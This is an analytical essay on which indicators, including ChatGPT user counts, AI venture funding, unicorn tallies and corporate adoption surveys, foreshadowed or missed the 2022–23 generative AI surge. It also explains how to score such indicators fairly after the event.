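# Which leading indicators missed the generative AI surge of 2022 and 2023

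## What happened, and how to test an indicator after the event

On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a program that answers typed messages in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which engineers train to predict text and can then tune to answer questions and hold conversations. Such models are one branch of generative AI, the AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. After the release, the public took up chatbots and other generative AI faster than almost anyone had forecast. The generative AI surge, or "the surge", is this rapid uptake from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2023.

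People were watching for a surge in AI. In 2022 investors tracked venture capital funding for AI firms and the number of unicorns, private companies valued at a billion dollars or more in their latest funding round. Consultants surveyed companies about whether they had adopted AI. Researchers compared models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and tracked training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others collected forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. A measure is a leading indicator if it changes before the event being forecast, and a lagging indicator if it changes afterwards. Sorting the 2022 measures into these two groups is difficult because anyone doing it now already knows what happened.

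### The course of the surge

OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free research preview. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted user feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, but did not mention a mass market. The technical novelty was modest. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to reward the model for the kind of reply people preferred. It had already used the same methods, with slightly different data collection, on an earlier model, InstructGPT. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and was often wordy.

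On 5 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that ChatGPT had launched on Wednesday and "today it crossed 1 million users", according to Entrepreneur India's *Internet Sensation ChatGPT Crosses 1 Million Users In 5 Days*. Later accounts often say a million registered users, though Altman wrote only "users". The difference hardly mattered then, because nearly everybody who had ever signed up for the five-day-old product had also used it that week. It mattered a good deal later, because as a product ages, the number of active users (people who use it at least once in a given week or month) can fall far below the number who have ever registered.

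For the next two months the public evidence is mostly web traffic. David F. Carr's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* (2023) gives monthly estimates from Similarweb, which tracks website traffic: about 153,000 visits to the chatbot's site in the last days of November, 266 million in December, 616 million in January and more than a billion in February. At the start of February, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS used traffic to estimate that the chatbot had 57 million monthly active users in its first month, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*, and 100 million in January 2023. The Reuters story *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Inquirer Business, 2023) quoted the UBS analysts as saying that in twenty years they could not recall "a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". It also reported that TikTok had taken nine months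 to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years.

ChatGPT's growth was interrupted at least once. In June 2023, traffic to its website fell by 9.7% and unique visitors by 5.7%, according to Similarweb's preliminary figures, and an article in Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that people were tiring of chatbots. On 6 November 2023, Altman told OpenAI's first developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*).

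Growth continued long after 2023. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users in September 2025, when it published *How people are using ChatGPT*. The economic paper behind that announcement, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, puts adoption at around 10% of the world's adults by July of that year. OpenAI had hoped for a billion users by early 2026 and missed the date, according to US media reports that AFP relayed in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026); it announced that it had passed the mark in the summer. The latest figure, from December 2026, is roughly 1.2 billion people a week, up from just over 900 million in February, and paying subscribers have passed 100 million, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. So even OpenAI's own forecast, made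 three years into the boom with all the internal data, was wrong by some months, this time because it was too high.

### The dispute over January 2023

The claim that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023 is probably the most repeated figure about the surge, and there is good reason to doubt it. In February 2023 the New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day two months after its debut. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short note on the Times article of that name, judged the 30 million figure much more reliable, because the 100 million figure relied on Similarweb, which estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect.

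UBS's user figure was an estimate. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, by Carr, says the UBS note drew "in part" on data from Similarweb, which cautions that its reports include estimates and extrapolations. UBS also seems to have converted traffic to people fairly directly. Analytics Drift's *OpenAI's ChatGPT reaches 100 million users* reports that Similarweb itself estimated 590 million visits from 100 million unique visitors in January, so the "monthly active users" in the headlines were very likely estimated visitors to the website. Some of those visitors may not have used ChatGPT. Carr mentions that the site was often overloaded that month and showed visitors a notice that it was unavailable. Someone who saw the notice on a laptop and tried again on a phone could be counted as two people without having sent a message.

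The definition of a user can't fully explain the gap, though, because the two accounts also give different numbers of visits. Similarweb's 616 million visits in January come to about 20 million a day, four times what the Times reported. Carr's figure for the last week of the month, about 25 million a day, is five times the newspaper's number. Some of the gap must come from the traffic estimates or from different definitions of a visit.

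The insiders' figure also has weaknesses. Its sources are anonymous, and nobody outside knows whether "users" meant people active in the past month or everyone who had ever signed up, or what day the count was made. Carr estimated that traffic was growing by 3.4% a day. If users grew at the same rate, a count of 30 million made two weeks before the end of January would have risen to about 48 million by the end of the month, still less than half of 100 million.

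On balance, the insiders' number is the better guide to the level, since it appears to come from people who could see the company's own data. Similarweb's series is still useful for measuring growth. If the firm overestimated every month by a similar factor, the ratio between months is still accurate, including the rise of about 2.3 times from December to January. That assumption may be wrong, since a firm extrapolating from a sample of browsers might well overestimate more in a month when ChatGPT was heavily covered in the news, but it is a weaker assumption than trusting the absolute numbers.

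### What a forecaster should have predicted

Does a threefold disagreement matter, if everyone agrees that something extraordinary happened? For the question of whether there was a surge, no. For scoring a forecast it matters a great deal, since the same prediction can come out right on one count and wrong on the other. Suppose someone had written down these questions on 29 November 2022:

| Question | On the UBS estimate | On the insiders' count |
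|---|---|---|
| Will a new chatbot have 25 million users within about two months? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it have 75 million? | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Will it reach 100 million monthly users faster than Instagram did? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it do so faster than TikTok did? | Yes | Unsettled |

The last two rows follow from Altman's announcement in November 2023. A product with 100 million weekly users has at least that many monthly users, so whichever estimate is used, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in under a year, faster than Instagram. The insiders' figure doesn't show when between February and November it reached that number, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT did so within TikTok's nine months.

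The size of a forecast's error also depends on which user count it is compared with. A guess of 10 million users by the end of January was too low by a factor of ten against UBS's figure of 100 million, and by a factor of three against the insiders' figure of 30 million. The implied growth rates differ less. Starting from one million users on 5 December, reaching 100 million by 31 January requires a doubling about every nine days, and reaching 30 million requires one about every twelve. This comparison is crude because the starting and finishing figures may not count the same thing, but it suggests that a growth forecast that was roughly right by one count would be roughly right by the other.

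An indicator's apparent growth also depends on its unit and on what it covers. Headlines reported that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in February 2023 and 100 million weekly users in November 2023. A reader who missed the change of unit would conclude that use had not grown in nine months. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* reported Similarweb figures for OpenAI's whole website, where visits rose seventeenfold, from 18 million in November 2022 to 304 million in December. Visits to the chatbot's own site rose more than 1,700 times over the same two months, from 153,000 to 266 million, because the site had existed for only a day or so of November.

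Later company figures are more consistent but still need careful reading. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it excludes anyone under 18. For the totals it announces, OpenAI has counted logged-in users by account and logged-out visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traced this to a footnote in the company's own study, and added that nobody outside the company knows when it began to include logged-out visitors. Polls avoid double counting because they ask people directly. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes a poll by the research group in which about 35% of registered voters reported having used ChatGPT in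 the past week. Polls are subject to memory and sampling errors, but these differ from the errors in company counts, so polls are a helpful check on figures from a company that sells advertising based on the size of its audience.

### Three forecasts in one

The question "Did anyone see it coming?" covers at least three things a forecaster could have predicted or missed: capability, uptake and timing. Capability means that language models would become good enough for ordinary people to want to use them. Uptake means that the public would adopt them in large numbers, which does not follow from their being good. Timing means that all this would happen in the winter of 2022–23, rather than two years earlier or five years later.

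According to its launch post, ChatGPT was built on a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. The capability, or most of it, therefore existed for much of the year while the public paid little attention. From 30 November, anyone could talk to the model for free, in a format that needed no instructions. A perfect measure of model quality would have shown a large rise well before the surge and could not have identified the month the surge would begin.

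Timing is also where the arithmetic is hardest on a forecaster. The probability of the whole event is a product:

P(surge that winter) = P(capability) × P(uptake, given capability) × P(that winter, given both)

In an invented example, a well-informed forecaster in 2022 gives an 80% chance that models will become good enough within two and a half years, and a 30% chance of mass uptake if they do. The forecaster has no idea when a company will release the right product, so spreads the date evenly over the next ten quarters, giving each one 10%. The probability of the surge starting in any particular quarter is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4%. The forecaster was right to be confident about capability, was arguably too low on uptake, and had no way of knowing the date, though 2.4% looks like a failure in hindsight. (OpenAI's staff decided the date, and most of them did not expect the result either.)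 Anyone who says an indicator "missed" the surge should specify which of the three it could have been expected to catch. It would be unfair to mark down benchmark scores for failing to reveal a launch date, and just as odd to credit a rise in venture funding as a forecast of uptake when investors were backing companies that sold something else.

### The test

A fair test puts the indicator back in its own time. It can go in five steps.

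1. Fix a cut-off date. Here it is 29 November 2022, the last day whose information counts.
2. Use vintage data, meaning figures as their publishers first gave them, before later revisions.
3. Write down the indicator's reading on that date, and the rule by which the reading counts as a signal (funding up by half on the year before, for instance).
4. Note the lead time, the interval between the signal and the event.
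5. Apply the same rule to other years and other technologies, and count the hits, misses and false alarms.

The step people most often skip is using vintage data, meaning the figures that were available at the time. Even counts of web visits can change. Early reports of Similarweb's data gave 590 million visits for January 2023, but by March the company's figure was 616 million. The difference may be a revision or a change of scope, but either way somebody who looks the number up today gets a figure that nobody had in early February. Investment totals also change, sometimes by much more. The date of publication matters separately from the period a figure describes. A report on the third quarter of 2022 that came out in January 2023 fails the test, although every event in it took place before the cut-off. The GPT-3.5 training date is a borderline case because it describes early 2022, but an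 outsider who learned it from OpenAI's launch post was one day too late.

A signal that comes the evening before the surge is of little use to anyone who has to hire staff or write a law. One that comes ten years before and stays on the whole time is hardly a signal, because it would have been on before an event in any of those years. The rule therefore has to include a window, a stated period within which the surge must follow the signal for it to count as a hit.

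This last idea comes from economics. In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, working on the early warning of currency crises, partly with Saul Lizondo, treated each economic indicator as an alarm with a threshold. If the indicator crossed its threshold and a crisis followed within 24 months, the signal was good; if no crisis followed, it was noise. Every month in the record then falls into one of four boxes, and the same boxes serve for surges:

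| | Surge follows | No surge follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (miss) | D (correct silence) |

Their noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet periods in which the alarm went off, divided by the share of pre-crisis periods in which it did:

noise-to-signal = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

A low ratio is good. At a ratio of 1 the alarm goes off equally often whether or not a crisis is coming, and is worthless. Statisticians in other fields usually work with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a signal appears before a surge than when no surge follows:

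likelihood ratio = [A / (A + C)] ÷ [B / (B + D)]

The likelihood ratio is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio, so a noise-to-signal ratio of one half is a likelihood ratio of 2. The likelihood ratio is more convenient for forecasting because forecasters can multiply their starting odds by it.

### A worked example

An indicator might have a record of twenty periods, four just before a surge and sixteen quiet. Suppose it signaled before three of the four surges and in four of the sixteen quiet periods. Then A is 3, B is 4, C is 1 and D is 12. The hit rate is 3/4, or 0.75, and the false alarm rate is 4/16, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the noise-to-signal ratio is one third.

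Catching three of the four surges is a respectable score, but the indicator gave seven signals, so someone who announced a surge at every signal would have been wrong four times. This isn't a defect of the indicator, because surges are rare and even a modest rate of false alarms over many quiet periods can produce more false alarms than there are surges. The opposite failure is easier to overlook. An indicator that never gives a signal has no false alarms and is correct in sixteen of the twenty periods (80%), but it is useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure for rare events.

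With only four surges in the example, a single hit or miss changes the ratio a lot. It would be 4 if the indicator had caught all four surges and 2 if it had caught two. With three successes in four tries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

### Hindsight and the single case

Knowing the outcome distorts every step of the test. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated the ending he had given them as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A written rule and a cut-off date work better than an instruction to ignore the outcome because they leave less to judgement.

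The more serious danger with indicators is probably selection. Suppose twenty useless measures existed in November 2022, and each gave a signal a quarter of the time. On the day before the launch, about five of them would have been giving a signal by chance, and the probability of at least one doing so is over 99%. A writer who went looking in 2023 for a chart that had predicted ChatGPT was therefore almost certain to find one. Someone choosing a threshold after the event can also set it just below the reading on the day, or count a vague prediction that chatbots would some day be popular as a correct forecast of the winter in which they became so.

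There was only one generative AI surge, so the measured hit rate of any indicator is either 0% or 100%, and neither is believable. A common remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count before dividing. The rule gives an indicator a hit rate of 1/2 before any surge has been observed, 2/3 after one hit, and 1/3 after one miss. Applied to the false alarms in the example, it changes 4 in 16 to 5 in 18, about 0.28. The likelihood ratio then starts at 1.8 and moves to 2.4 after a hit or 1.2 after a miss. An indicator that missed is weaker than it seemed, but a single miss does not show that it is worthless.

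Most of the evidence about an indicator therefore has to come from the quiet years, which far outnumber the surge years. An indicator that hit a record high in 2022 deserves little credit if it also did so in several earlier years when no surge followed. Including technologies other than AI can add to the number of surges, but this requires assuming that their uptake works in a similar way.

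## Venture funding and unicorn counts

Venture investment in AI companies fell for most of 2022 and was still falling in November, although it ought to be a good leading indicator of an AI surge because investors bet on the future. The number of AI unicorns was still rising slowly. Neither trend had much to do with chatbots, and both depended a good deal on how research firms compile the figures.

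### Who counts, and what they count

No government keeps a full register of start-up investment, so private firms compile the figures from whatever information becomes public. CB Insights and PitchBook, both American, sell data on private companies. Quid, an analytics company, supplies the investment figures in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

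Venture funding trackers define AI companies broadly. Quid runs language-processing software over news, blogs, company records and patents to find AI firms among more than eight million companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). That report lists GAC Aion, a Chinese electric carmaker, as the recipient of the largest private AI investment of 2022. Language processing and customer support, the category closest to a chatbot, received about $1 billion of the $92 billion total. In CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023), the most valuable AI unicorn was ByteDance, TikTok's owner, at $225 billion.

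Some entries look like mistakes. Stanford HAI's table of the five largest private deals of 2022 includes $2.15 billion for Idience, a South Korean drug developer, and $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone company. Uali's deal alone put Argentina tenth in the world for AI investment. Yet the summary in the same edition lists GAC Aion, Anduril and Celonis as the three largest deals, which can't be right if the Idience and Uali deals are real. If those two are errors, they inflate the year's total by about 4%.

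The firms also have to decide when a deal happened. CB Insights excludes loans and research partnerships and counts only money that investors actually paid in the quarter, so a promise of $20 million with $8 million up front counts as $8 million. Acquisitions are harder to date because they can take a year to complete. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, among the big deals of 2021, while the next edition lists it as the largest of 2022. NortonLifeLock's $8 billion purchase of Avast also moved from 2021 to 2022. Together the two deals make up 15% of the total corporate investment that Stanford HAI first reported for 2022.

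A unicorn's valuation comes from the sale of a small stake. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a company, the whole company is worth $1 billion on paper and counts as a unicorn. That valuation stays the same until the company sells shares again, while the share prices of listed companies change every day. A company that fears a lower price can put off raising money for as long as its cash lasts. In Sifted's *AI investment is down by 36%* (2022), Nathan Benaich, a London investor who co-writes an annual report also called *State of AI*, gave this lag as the reason private AI valuations kept growing in 2022 while public ones fell.

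The valuation set at a unicorn's last funding round is often too high from the start. Finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev calculated the value of 135 American unicorns from the share terms in their legal filings and found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. New investors often receive protections that older shares lack, but the headline valuation is calculated as if every share had them.

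CB Insights' unicorn list can also be late. Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $580 million in 2022, which valued it at at least $1 billion unless the investors bought more than 58% of the company. CB Insights did not count it as a unicorn until the first quarter of 2023. At the end of that quarter, CB Insights still listed OpenAI at $20 billion, although Microsoft's January investment had valued it at $29 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (2023).

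### What a forecaster could have read

Later accounts usually cite the fall reported by Stanford HAI. Private investment in AI dropped from $125.4 billion in 2021 to $91.9 billion in 2022, the first decrease in a decade, and the number of newly funded AI companies dropped from 1,669 to 1,392. But Stanford HAI published those figures in April 2023, just over four months after the cut-off date of 29 November 2022. The edition available at the cut-off ended with 2021, a record year, and reported that private investment had more than doubled that year to $93.5 billion.

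In the autumn of 2022, a forecaster needed quarterly reports to see that year's AI venture funding, and they showed a decline. PitchBook's *Q3 2022 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (2022) put funding at $59.3 billion for the first nine months, against $118.9 billion for the whole of 2021. At that pace, the year would end a third lower. Benaich's team projected a fall of 36%. CB Insights later reported a 34% fall, from $69.7 billion to $45.8 billion, according to TechNewsLit (2023). PitchBook's figure for 2021 is 70% higher than CB Insights' because the two firms define AI differently, but they agree closely on the size of the fall.

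The unicorn count was more ambiguous. AI companies had been joining the list at a record pace in 2021, with 18 in the first quarter and 24 in the second, according to CB Insights' *AI In Numbers Q2 2021* (2021). Its later figures run as follows:

| Quarter | New AI unicorns | Total AI unicorns |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 14 | 151 |
| Q2 2022 | 13 | 159 |
| Q3 2022 | 2 | 161 |
| Q4 2022 | 5 | 165 |
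| Q1 2023 | 5 | 170 |

In some quarters the total number of AI unicorns rises by less than the number of new entrants, because companies leave the list when they go public or are acquired. Working backwards gives at least 137 AI unicorns at the end of 2021. The total rose in every quarter of 2022 because very little can lower it. The number of new entrants is a more sensitive measure, and it had fallen almost to zero by the third quarter. A forecaster would have read that as a sign that investors were losing interest.

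Unicorn counts barely reflected the surge even while it was under way. About 34 AI companies became unicorns in 2022. In 2023 the number was 20, out of 95 new unicorns of all kinds, according to Global Security Mag's *AI Companies Made One-Fifth of All New Unicorns in 2023*. The mix did shift toward generative AI companies, which were three of the five new AI unicorns in the first quarter of 2023 and five of the seven in the second. The same article gives a total of 214 AI unicorns in early 2024, after three more had joined, or about 211 at the end of 2023. That total and CB Insights' 165 for the end of 2022 must come from different lists, because the gap between them is 46 companies, a 28% increase, while only 20 AI companies became unicorns in 2023.

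### A revision that hides a fall

Funding figures, including Stanford HAI's totals for corporate investment in AI, also change after publication. Corporate investment, Stanford HAI's broadest measure, adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to private investment, which covers venture capital and private equity deals in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The 2023 edition of its AI Index report put the total for 2022 at $189.6 billion. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave $189.2 billion for 2023.

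A reader who put the two editions side by side would conclude that investment had been flat. The 2024 edition nevertheless describes a decrease of about 20%, and it is correct, because Stanford HAI had raised the figure for 2022 to $234.95 billion in the meantime. The comparison that counts is within one edition:

(189.16 − 234.95) ÷ 234.95 = −19.5%

The revision added $45.4 billion, or 24%, to a year that was already over. About three quarters of it came from mergers and acquisitions, which went from $83.4 billion to $117.2 billion, and the rest from private investment. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so its estimates for past years tend to grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has raised them again:

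| Edition | Private investment, 2021 | Private investment, 2022 | Corporate investment, 2021 | Corporate investment, 2022 | Corporate investment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $93.5bn | | $176.5bn | | |
| 2023 | $125.4bn | $91.9bn | $276.1bn | $189.6bn | |
| 2024 | $132.4bn | $103.4bn | $337.4bn | $235.0bn | $189.2bn |
| 2026 | $145.4bn | $113.0bn | $360.7bn | $253.3bn | $201.0bn |

Stanford HAI's total for private investment in 2021 has doubled since it was first published, but the estimated decline from 2021 to 2022 has changed much less. It was 27% in the 2023 edition and 22% in both later ones. A forecaster who compared the first published figures, $93.5 billion for 2021 and $91.9 billion for 2022, would have seen a fall of only 2%. Comparing years within a single edition would have avoided this error.

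Counts of newly funded AI companies are even less reliable. Stanford HAI's 2022 AI Index reported 746 for 2021 and described a three-year decline, but the next edition reported 1,669 for the same year. Revisions can also lower the count. The reported growth of 40.6% to 1,812 companies in 2023 implies about 1,290 for 2022, roughly 100 fewer than Stanford HAI first reported.

The other firms also revise their totals. CB Insights' first total for 2021 was $66.8 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *Tiger Global Was the Biggest Investor in AI at the End of 2021*, and by the spring of 2023 it had risen to $72.1 billion. Undercounting is worst in the latest quarter because some deals take months to come to light. PitchBook's *Q1 2022 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (2022) reported that AI funding had fallen by 21% from the previous quarter to $23.9 billion. A year later,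 PitchBook described $22.7 billion as a 20% fall from the first quarter of 2022, which implies that it had raised its figure for that quarter to about $28.4 billion. Measured against the original figure for the end of 2021, the drop would have been only 6%. PitchBook has probably revised that figure too, but the latest quarter's figure, which forecasters care about most, is still the most likely to be too low.

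### Interest rates and the general slump

The fall in 2022 is usually attributed mainly to rising interest rates, not AI. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero at the start of the year to just under 4% in early November. Higher rates hurt start-ups more than most businesses because nearly all of their value lies in the distant future. If investors expect a stake to be worth $1 billion in ten years and want a return of 10% a year, they will pay $386 million for it today. If they want 14%, they will pay $270 million, or 30% less, even though the company's prospects are the same.

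Investors were also getting less money back. Stock market listings of AI companies fell from 104 in 2021 to 26 by early October 2022, Sifted reported. *Tough Economy Hits AI Startups* (2022), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised an analysts' report that put the proceeds from sales and listings of AI companies at $27 billion in the first half of 2022, down from $144.2 billion a year earlier. Investors who can't sell their old stakes have less money for new ones, whatever they think of the technology.

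If this explanation is right, AI funding should have fallen about as much as other venture funding. At the beginning of 2022 it did: PitchBook wrote that AI investment had "slumped in line with the market". The evidence for the autumn is less clear. Sifted reported a 36% fall for AI against 53% for all venture capital, but the two figures probably cover different periods. The 36% is a projection for the whole year, and the article gives no period for the 53%. If the periods did match, AI's share of venture funding would have risen by more than a third, which is the kind of signal a forecaster wants. But CB Insights put AI funding for the third quarter at $8.2 billion, 55% less than a year before, so AI's advantage disappears on a quarterly comparison. For the full year, TechNewsLit described AI as declining by a third "like other tech sectors".

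Some parts of AI did much worse than the market. Funding for start-ups offering cloud-based AI was on track to fall 87.7%, according to *Tough Economy Hits AI Startups*. The analysts behind that figure still refused to call the slump an "AI winter", the field's name for a long loss of interest and money. They expected investment to double by 2025, partly because of multimodal AI (systems that handle images or sound as well as text) and general-purpose models. They were right about the direction and largely right about the cause, but they based their forecast on the technology, since the funding data in the same report showed a decline.

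The slump explanation therefore holds up fairly well. It also means the 2022 fall carried almost no information about AI, so a forecaster who took the fall as a warning about demand for chatbots was misreading the effects of monetary policy.

### When the generative AI money arrived

Total private investment in AI might have hidden a boom in generative AI. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index puts private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 figure of just under $3 billion. (The chapter's summary describes this as "nearly octupling", which seems to confuse an increase of nearly eight times the old figure with a final figure nearly eight times as large.) Generative AI's share of private AI investment rose from about 3% to more than a quarter in one year. But this was the first edition to report generative AI separately, so the series was not available in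 2022.

The dates of individual funding rounds give a more detailed picture. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Jasper, which sells a tool for writing marketing copy, announced their rounds within a day of each other in October 2022. VentureBeat's *10 new AI unicorns flying high in 2022* (2022) describes Hugging Face's round. CB Insights dates the rounds of early 2023, and Stanford HAI dates OpenAI's and those of June.

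| Date | Company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million |
| May 2022 | Hugging Face | $100 million |
| October 2022 | Stability AI | $101 million |
| October 2022 | Jasper | $125 million |
| **30 November 2022** | **Release of ChatGPT** | |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10 billion |
| February 2023 | Anthropic | $400 million |
| March 2023 | Character.AI | $150 million |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | $300 million |
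| March 2023 | Adept | $350 million |
| June 2023 | Cohere | $270 million |
| June 2023 | Inflection AI | $1.3 billion |

These companies raised about $0.9 billion in the eight months before the launch and $12.8 billion in the seven months after it. Without OpenAI, they still raised three times as much after the launch as before. The table covers only a selection of well-known deals, but the annual totals show much the same pattern, with investment mostly following user adoption.

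Microsoft's deal with OpenAI distorts the funding figures for generative AI. The deal, announced 54 days after ChatGPT's release, combined cash with cloud credits, profit sharing and joint research. Stanford HAI's 2023 total of $25.2 billion very probably includes it, since S&P Global (2024) arrived at a similar total and singled out a $10 billion deal within it. Without the OpenAI deal, generative AI funding would have grown about fivefold in 2023. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 can't be fully included in Stanford HAI's series, which totals only about $0.8 billion for that year. PitchBook's *Generative AI VC Trends* (2023) sensibly separates deals of this kind, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, from conventional venture capital.

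In the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT's site passed a billion visits a month, the reported direction of AI funding depended on whether a research firm counted the $10 billion Microsoft deal. PitchBook counted it and reported $22.7 billion, up 43% on the previous quarter. CB Insights at first did not, and reported $5.4 billion, down 43% and the lowest since early 2018. Without the $10 billion, PitchBook would have reported a 20% fall. CB Insights seems to have started counting the deal within three months. Rolfe (2023), in *Funding declines but generative AI sees upticks in deal count*, relayed its next report, which described second-quarter funding of $9.4 billion as a 38% decrease. That implies about $15 billion for the first quarter, nearly $10 billion more than the firm had originally published.

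Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year* (2024) reported CB Insights' finding that AI funding fell by only 10% in 2023, while all venture funding fell by 42%. If the AI total includes Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, the remainder fell by about 31%. AI funding held up better than the market either way, but the gap became clear only after the surge had begun.

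### The case for the investors

Total funding is a crude indicator, and the best case for funding data rests on a small group of specialists who moved before ChatGPT's launch. On 19 September 2022, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, published *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, with OpenAI's GPT-3 credited as a co-author. They argued that making the billions of people who do knowledge or creative work even 10% more productive could be worth trillions of dollars. They thought models had become good enough and cheap enough for successful applications to start appearing right away. The essay also included a table of guesses about what models would be able to do with text, code, images and video by 2023, 2025 and 2030.

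In October Benaich told Sifted that "we can expect a boom in AI-first startups, particularly in creative domains". A week later Stability AI and Jasper each raised money at a valuation of at least $1 billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest more in OpenAI. These were real signals, available to anyone reading the technology press before the cut-off date.

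Huang and Grady were right about capability and close on timing. They were also right that uptake would be large, but they expected it to come through tools for writers, programmers and designers, and did not forecast a free, general-purpose chatbot with a hundred million users. Venture deals had the same slant. Stability AI made images, and Jasper sold subscriptions to marketing departments and depended on OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT arrived as a competitor to it. Many investors were responding to the success of image generators over the summer. PitchBook found that deals for image and video tools took off in 2022, while deals for companies building core AI models barely passed 80, about the same as in 2021. Midjourney, one of the most popular image generators, took no venture money, so funding data could not have captured it.

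The October rounds for Stability AI and Jasper were also small, totaling $226 million, or a quarter of one percent of the private AI investment that Stanford HAI first reported for 2022. A threshold on total investment could not have detected them. A forecaster had to know which two deals to look at, and in the same months venture firms were writing confident essays about other technologies, including cryptocurrency projects that never found a mass audience. The warning also came at most ten weeks ahead.

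The 2021 boom is a less obvious funding signal, but on paper a better one. Suppose the signal is a year in which private AI investment at least doubles, and it counts as correct if a surge begins in the following calendar year. The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, which met the cut-off, shows two such years. No surge followed the first, 2014, but one followed the second, 2021. In the six years between, the rule correctly gave no signal. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, gives a hit rate of 2/3 and a false alarm rate of 2/9, for a likelihood ratio of 3.

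A rule that predicts a surge from venture funding would be a useful indicator, but this one was written with hindsight. A forecaster using quarterly figures would have seen a signal in 2021 and lost it by the autumn of 2022. A more serious problem is that funding for start-ups of every kind roughly doubled in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, so the same rule would also have predicted surges in financial software and most other sectors that venture firms fund. Dividing AI funding by all venture funding removes the effect of the general boom, but it also removes most of the 2021 signal.

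## Company adoption surveys

Adoption surveys measure companies' reported use of AI, whereas funding figures reflect what investors hope companies will buy. The best-known survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), was published about a week after ChatGPT's release and concluded that adoption had reached a plateau. Half of respondents said their organizations had adopted AI, down from 56% a year earlier and a peak of 58% in 2019. Michael Chui, a McKinsey partner who worked on the survey, told VentureBeat (2022) that the plateau surprised him because he saw potential for AI in nearly every industry.

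### What McKinsey measured

McKinsey collected the answers online from 3 to 27 May 2022 and again from 15 to 17 August, ending three and a half months before ChatGPT's release. Of the 1,492 respondents, 744 said their organizations had adopted AI in at least one function, such as marketing or manufacturing. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall from 56% to 50%. But the respondents weren't a random sample of the world's companies, and a change in who answered could move the figure by several points.

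The definition of adoption also changed twice before 2022, and again in 2025. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest edition, list the definitions:

| Survey years | Share of respondents reporting adoption | What counted as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | Using AI in a core part of the business or at scale |
| 2018, 2019 | 47%, 58% | Embedding at least one AI capability in processes or products |
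| 2020, 2021, 2022 | 50%, 56%, 50% | Adopting AI in at least one function |
| 2023, early 2024, later 2024 | 55%, 72%, 78% | The same |
| 2025, 2026 | 88%, 89% | Regularly using AI in at least one function |

McKinsey's claim that adoption had "more than doubled" since 2017 compares a figure based on a strict definition with one based on a looser definition. The eight-point fall in 2020 also coincided with a new definition. Only three readings from before ChatGPT are comparable with one another, too few to be much evidence for a plateau.

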